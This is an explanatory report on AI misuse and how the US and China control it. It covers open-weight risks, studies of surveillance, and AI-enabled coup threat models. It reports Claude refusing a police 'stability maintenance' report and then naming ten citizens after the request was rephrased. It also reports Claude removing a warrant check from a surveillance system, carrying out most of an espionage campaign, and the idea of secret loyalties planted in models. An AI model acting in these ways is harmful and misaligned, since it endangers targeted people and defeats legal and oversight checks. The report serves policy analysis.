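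*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test, in which models find and exploit software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57-point gain over Kimi K3 that it would otherwise have made. The released model still solves more than twice as many of these tasks as Kimi K3, though Moonshot says it remains behind the best closed models.

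The removal doesn't seem to have hurt the model's ordinary programming much. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot would need to publish the unfiltered model's score on the same test to show the exact effect. The model's programming skill may also explain why the removal achieved so little, since a model that is good at programming can find many software flaws without having been trained on attacks.

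Removing knowledge from a model has one advantage over training it to refuse. Someone who downloads the model can weaken its refusals, but would have to teach it anything it never learned. That takes data, skill and computing power, which may deter an ordinary criminal but probably not a foreign intelligence agency.

It is hard to tell whether the Chinese government deserves any credit. A week before Moonshot's announcement, the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before then, although officials may have told the company what was coming. The 2025 framework had recommended a similar removal, but only for weapons such as nuclear and biological weapons. Moonshot also had commercial reasons to look responsible, since the US government was threatening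 it with sanctions.

### What happens once the weights are public?

China's standard applies to companies that provide AI services to the public. Almost all its safeguards depend on the company's servers, where the company can check identities, filter words, add labels and suspend users. Someone who runs a downloaded model privately has no account to suspend and can leave out the filters and labels. The standard also covers models that run on phones and other devices, which must fetch new keyword lists when they go online, but this works only if people use the company's official version.

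TC260, the government's own expert committee, accepts that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer can't repair every copy. The new framework lists things that people who download open models must not do, but it isn't law, and people who already break the law to commit fraud are unlikely to follow it.

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model is harder, because it would take at least ten H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, to hold the weights. For now, a small-time criminal can't run the model on his own computer, but he could rent access to a copy from a careless hosting company or use a smaller model.

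Chinese police can still use payment or phone records to track down some people who misuse open models inside China. They have much less power abroad, where five-sixths of the world's people live. Someone in Lagos can use a model published in Beijing to defraud a pensioner in Ohio without any of the data passing through China.

Controlling Chinese models wouldn't fully protect China either. State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned in September that American models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

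Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for this. Safeguards that block questions about malware can also hinder the people trying to remove it. Moonshot similarly argues that open models let more organisations check old software that gets little attention.

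The government would have more control if it checked models before developers published the weights. It could do this through its registry or the proposed export controls, but Chinese developers might then lose foreign users, and so far Beijing has mostly chosen to keep those users.

### American controls in 2026

The United States has also begun to control which models companies release, without a general licensing law. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order says it does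 not create a licensing requirement.

In late September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. It is too early to know whether any of these measures reduces misuse.

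The American approach shares some weaknesses with the Chinese one. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework, so outsiders can't check what the government tests or why it stops a model. A company can also leave a voluntary agreement, though it might hesitate after what happened to Anthropic.

The withdrawal in June is still the clearest case in either country of a government quickly taking a frontier model off the market. It worked because Anthropic's models are closed. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have come too late, just as a Chinese order to withdraw Kimi K3 would today. Whether a model is open or closed therefore seems to matter more for misuse by private users than whether its government is democratic. America's advantage could disappear if its developers published models this capable.

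### Is there less AI fraud in China?

The best evidence would be a comparison of the harm criminals do with AI in each country, but no published figures allow a fair one. American totals for online fraud rely heavily on complaints from victims, while Chinese police mostly publish the cases they have solved. Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. Many of the gangs that defraud Chinese people work from Southeast Asia, so a high Chinese figure wouldn't show that China's rules for domestic AI services had failed.

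Data on more dangerous misuse are no better. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the US military academy at West Point, found no apparent plans to systematically measure how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism.

Researchers could learn more by asking random samples of people in both countries the same questions about fraud. They could also send the same harmful requests to each country's most popular AI services, with all safeguards on. That would test the Chinese rules where they should work best, on services that a company still controls.

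## Does central control make misuse by the state more likely?

Central control makes misuse by the state more likely because it weakens the institutions that could stop it. A government usually wants to stop criminals from misusing AI, but stopping misuse by the police depends largely on whether anyone outside the government can intervene. In China the party appoints the judges, controls the news media and never faces a competitive election, so a victim's main hope is that the officers' superiors will object.

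China's 2021 personal data law covers government bodies as well as companies, but if a government body breaks it, the main remedy is an order from a higher body to correct the violation.

Checks on power work best when they are independent. Suppose a court, a newspaper and an election each have a 50% chance of stopping some abuse. If they act independently, the abuse gets past all of them one time in eight. If one party controls all three, they will tend to fail together, and the abuse could get past all of them up to half the time.

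Central leaders can restrain local officials, though, sometimes quickly. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid-19 health codes on 1,317 bank depositors' phones red, which barred them from travelling and kept them from protesting. After a public outcry, the city's party discipline body punished five officials within days, much faster than most lawsuits. But the leadership had nothing to lose by punishing them. In Xinjiang the leadership itself wanted the surveillance, so nobody above the police had a reason to stop it.

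### Does face recognition reduce protest?

A government without outside checks may want to use AI against its critics, but that doesn't mean the AI works. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest, whether it reduces later unrest, and what happens to the companies that sell it. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database that extracts events from news reports. They matched these with 28,023 contracts between security agencies and face recognition companies. In simplified form, they estimated

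purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, and the quarter effect removes changes that affected the whole country.

This comparison could still be misleading, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. The economists therefore also looked at how unrest changed with the weather. A storm can keep protesters at home, or cause hardship that brings them out, but police have no obvious reason to buy face recognition because of the storm itself. If purchases rise after unrest that the weather helped to cause, the police are probably responding to the unrest.

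A statistical procedure picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations. It also took into account whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, since the weather hardly matters when nobody is considering a protest. The table shows how many standard deviations purchases rose after unrest rose by one standard deviation.

| What police bought | Plain comparison | Using the weather |
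|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| High-resolution cameras | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Both together | 0.68 | 1.05 |

Most of the extra face recognition purchases came in the quarter after the unrest. The weather-based estimates may be higher than the plain comparison because news reports measure unrest inaccurately, which makes the plain comparison understate the effect. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

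To find out whether the technology reduced unrest, the economists couldn't simply compare places with more and less of it, because police buy it where they expect trouble. They asked instead whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where police had already bought more AI:

unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI) + the other terms

The estimates were 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI than average, the effect of the weather was therefore 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a quarter smaller than in an average prefecture. Weather that would lead to 12 extra incidents in an average prefecture would lead to about nine there. Where police had built up both AI and cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services,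 so the smaller effect probably isn't just because high-tech cities are calmer.

The companies that sold to the police gained too. Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these companies released about 11 more software products than they otherwise would have, a 49 percent increase. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that won other government contracts in places with as much unrest, which roughly tripled their chances. Companies without contracts didn't seem to do worse as a result.

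The economists conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other. Unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases help the industry improve, and better AI helps the government stay in power. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

### How much does this evidence prove?

The evidence that AI reduced unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases. In the basic analysis, a result that large would arise about one time in 20 even if the technology had no effect, though adding statistical controls makes the evidence somewhat stronger. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI did not vary by chance. A police force that buys face recognition may also recruit more informants or detain more organisers, and those measures could explain the fall in unrest. The economists found that neither police hiring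 nor the career incentives of local politicians explained the result, but they had no data on informants or detentions.

Journalists may also report fewer protests from heavily policed places. The economists reply that censors mostly leave local unrest alone, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. Even if the technology does reduce protest, people may be as angry as before but more afraid to show it.

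The finding about innovation covers only face recognition. Beraja and colleagues couldn't tell whether police demand drew engineers away from other kinds of AI, and they describe most of the new products as small improvements. The data also end before police began using language models.

The study's main limit for this question is that it covers only China, and an elected government might also buy cameras after a riot. The export study described earlier helps somewhat, because it linked unrest to purchases of Chinese surveillance AI in autocracies and weak democracies but not in mature democracies. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that governments with few checks turn to surveillance AI when they face protest, and weaker evidence that the technology works.

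### People who hide their views

Repression could also make AI less useful to the government. Eddie Yang's experiment in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, described earlier, found that repression made censorship software less accurate because people hid their views. Chinese internet users also invent puns, homophones and cultural references to get past the software, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and each one gives the developers a new problem.

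According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Yang could improve the censorship software by adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter. China's censors may therefore benefit from free speech outside China.

Even with good data, prediction software can also flag far more innocent people than real targets. Suppose one person in 10,000 in a city of 10 million is planning a protest. Software that flags 90 percent of the planners and 1 percent of everyone else would flag 900 planners and about 100,000 other people. As with face recognition, a higher threshold would flag fewer innocent people but miss more of the planners. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, calls this problem "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and adds that officials have reasons to manipulate the figures that would show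 how well the software works.

Yang's argument and the results of *AI-tocracy* are about different tasks, so they don't really conflict. People can hide their opinions much more easily than they can hide their faces every day, so repression should weaken software that judges what people think more than software that recognises who was in the street. False alarms also matter less to a government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people, as in Xinjiang.

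Language models probably weaken Yang's argument. They are trained on text from around the world, including a great deal of uncensored Chinese, so a police force can buy or download a model trained on text it can't collect at home, though the model might still misunderstand very recent jokes.

Surveillance hasn't made protest impossible, either. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), says that face recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. Yet people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid-19 lockdowns in 2022. The police were better at finding protesters afterwards than at preventing the protests.

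### Misuse abroad

A government can also use AI against people and organisations in other countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes the best-known case. The company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The group used Claude to target about 30 technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers broke into only a small number of the targets, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025). China's government rejected the accusation and said it opposes hacking.

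Outsiders can't check the attribution, which rests on Anthropic's own records of how people used Claude. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, but China is not the only country it has accused. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that Anthropic links to several governments.

| Country | What the users did with Claude |
|---|---|
| China | City police and state security offices reported on critics at home and abroad |
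| China | A probable contractor tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria |
| Iran | Two units linked to the security services built surveillance tools |
| Mali | A consultant built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards |
| Russia | Suspected state spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| United Arab Emirates | A user working for officials ran about 300 fake social media accounts |

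Anthropic links the Emirati operation to government officials with high confidence, but it has low confidence that the user in the Syrian case was a contractor for Chinese state security.

In one of the Chinese police cases, Claude at first refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude named 10 private citizens for what the authorities call "control", such as coercive questioning or close monitoring. Another office asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A religious affairs unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, which produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.

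Mali, which has a military government and almost no AI industry, may be the most revealing case. Malian law requires a court order for some surveillance records, but a consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the part of a surveillance system that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the state intelligence service had already installed the system on its own computers with a different model.

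Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI makes surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Lower costs could still greatly increase the number of people under surveillance. A state that could once afford to follow only its leading critics could start following their friends too. Klein also said some users moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them.

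These cases can't show how often each government misuses AI, because they include only people Anthropic caught misusing Claude. American agencies have used Claude under negotiated contracts, so similar work by them might not have broken Anthropic's rules.

### Surveillance in democracies

Democracies use a lot of surveillance AI too. Steven Feldstein, a political scientist at the Carnegie Endowment, made the first broad count in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019). He found such systems in at least 75 of 176 countries, including 51 percent of liberal democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies, which hold no real elections for national leaders. Liberal democracies are richer on average, which probably explains much of the difference.

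Feldstein's figures are now mainly of historical interest. The later export record, which began with his sources, lists buyers in 136 countries by 2021, compared with his count of 75. The two counts use different definitions, so the difference doesn't measure growth exactly, but having the technology clearly no longer sets autocracies apart.

Feldstein counted systems in use without judging whether each use was legitimate, so his survey doesn't show that democracies abuse surveillance as much as autocracies do. A city can use the same software to find a missing child or to identify everyone at a demonstration. In *Artificial intelligence and digital repression*, Feldstein explains why autocrats may gain more from AI surveillance. It costs less than traditional surveillance, helps them counter challenges from outside the regime, and makes them less dependent on officials who might be disloyal.

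In Britain, a court acted as an outside check on police use of face recognition. It didn't stop the technology from spreading, but it made the police set limits and explain them. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, had taken South Wales Police to court for using live face recognition in public places. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that their use of it had been unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The police wrote clearer rules and started again. London's police also use the technology and publish figures that critics can use. In the year to September 2025, they scanned more than three million faces, leading to over 900 arrests, and reported ten false alarms.

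Checks can also fail for years when the government keeps a programme secret. The US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with approval from a court that met in secret. The public learned of it only in 2013, when a contractor, Edward Snowden, illegally leaked documents to the press. After the leak, an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the programme was unlawful, and Congress ended it that year.

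In *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez look for authoritarian practices instead of authoritarian governments. They argue that AI can extend the reach of such practices, lower their cost and make it harder to hold anyone responsible, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism*. This approach makes sense, because an unwatched police department in a democracy can behave much like one in an autocracy, although in a democracy someone is more likely to find out and be able to stop it.

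### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested those checks in the United States. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording, and it refused on 26 February.

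On 3 March, Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, it challenged a parallel designation made under a different law.

In August the California court found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). But on 25 September the appeals court upheld the Washington designation by two votes to one. The majority said the department "had ample support" for concluding that Claude was a security risk, and accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk.

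On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also said Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in late November.

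The Pentagon's position has a good democratic argument behind it. Voters elect the president and Congress, but they don't elect Anthropic's leaders. A supplier that can forbid lawful uses of its product gains a say in military policy, and it could use that power for worse purposes than preventing surveillance.

But "lawful" may cover more than most voters realise. American agencies need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but they have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. This mattered less when analysts had to review the data by hand. An AI system could combine it with other records on millions of people, which would come close to mass surveillance without clearly breaking a law. Until Congress closes such gaps, a supplier's contract may be the only rule against such surveillance.

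The dispute shows that American legal checks are real but slow and uneven. Anthropic could refuse in public and sue the government twice, winning once. In China, Jack Ma disappeared from public view after one critical speech. However, the American appeals court ruled about three weeks after the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude. The majority also accepted the government's judgement on national security, as American judges often do, and mass surveillance would be most likely in that area. Neither court had to decide whether the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent would be legal.

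### Could a small group seize power?

More capable AI could weaken these checks everywhere. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom may refuse to carry out an order. In *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, Truex quotes the worry that autocracies using AI "would not have such limits". Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They think one person or a small group could use AI to seize power in any country, including an established democracy, and that the most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

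The argument is about future systems that are better than top human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, among other things. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways these systems could help with a coup. First, a leader could replace people with AI that obeys only him. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, but a robot army built to obey one person would not refuse. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

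Second, someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve the public while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could have such a system train the next generation of models and pass the loyalty on to them. Those models could eventually control military equipment. Third, a few people could have the strongest AI to themselves. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading developer could pull far ahead, and its leaders could use millions of copies of its AI to plan a takeover before anyone outside knew what the systems could do.

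The table shows the main safeguards they recommend.

| Danger | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| AI that obeys only a leader | Require AI to follow the law, and let no one person command enough military AI for a coup |
| Secret loyalties | Have independent teams inspect models, training data and code, with security that also binds senior executives |
| Exclusive access | Share the strongest AI with several independent bodies, and disclose what it can do |

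They also advise governments to avoid putting all frontier development into a single national project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

The argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials almost completely, which current systems can't do. It also assumes that a lead in software would turn into physical power before anyone reacted. But part of the third danger already exists, because Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have models much stronger than the ones they sell.

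Central control would make some of these dangers worse. China's leader already heads the party and the armed forces, and no independent court or legislature could insist on inspecting a military AI system. AI might let him rely on fewer people, which would remove one of the last limits on his power. America has more outside checks, but it also has the most capable AI, so the chance to seize power with AI could arise there first.

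The safeguards are also hard to keep in place. Claude's refusals didn't stop the Chinese police user who rephrased a request. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write rules against coups into their government contracts, but the Pentagon dropped Anthropic for insisting on much narrower limits. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company can plant a secret loyalty throughout the armed forces. But a government that depended less on any one company would also find it easier to replace one that refuses.
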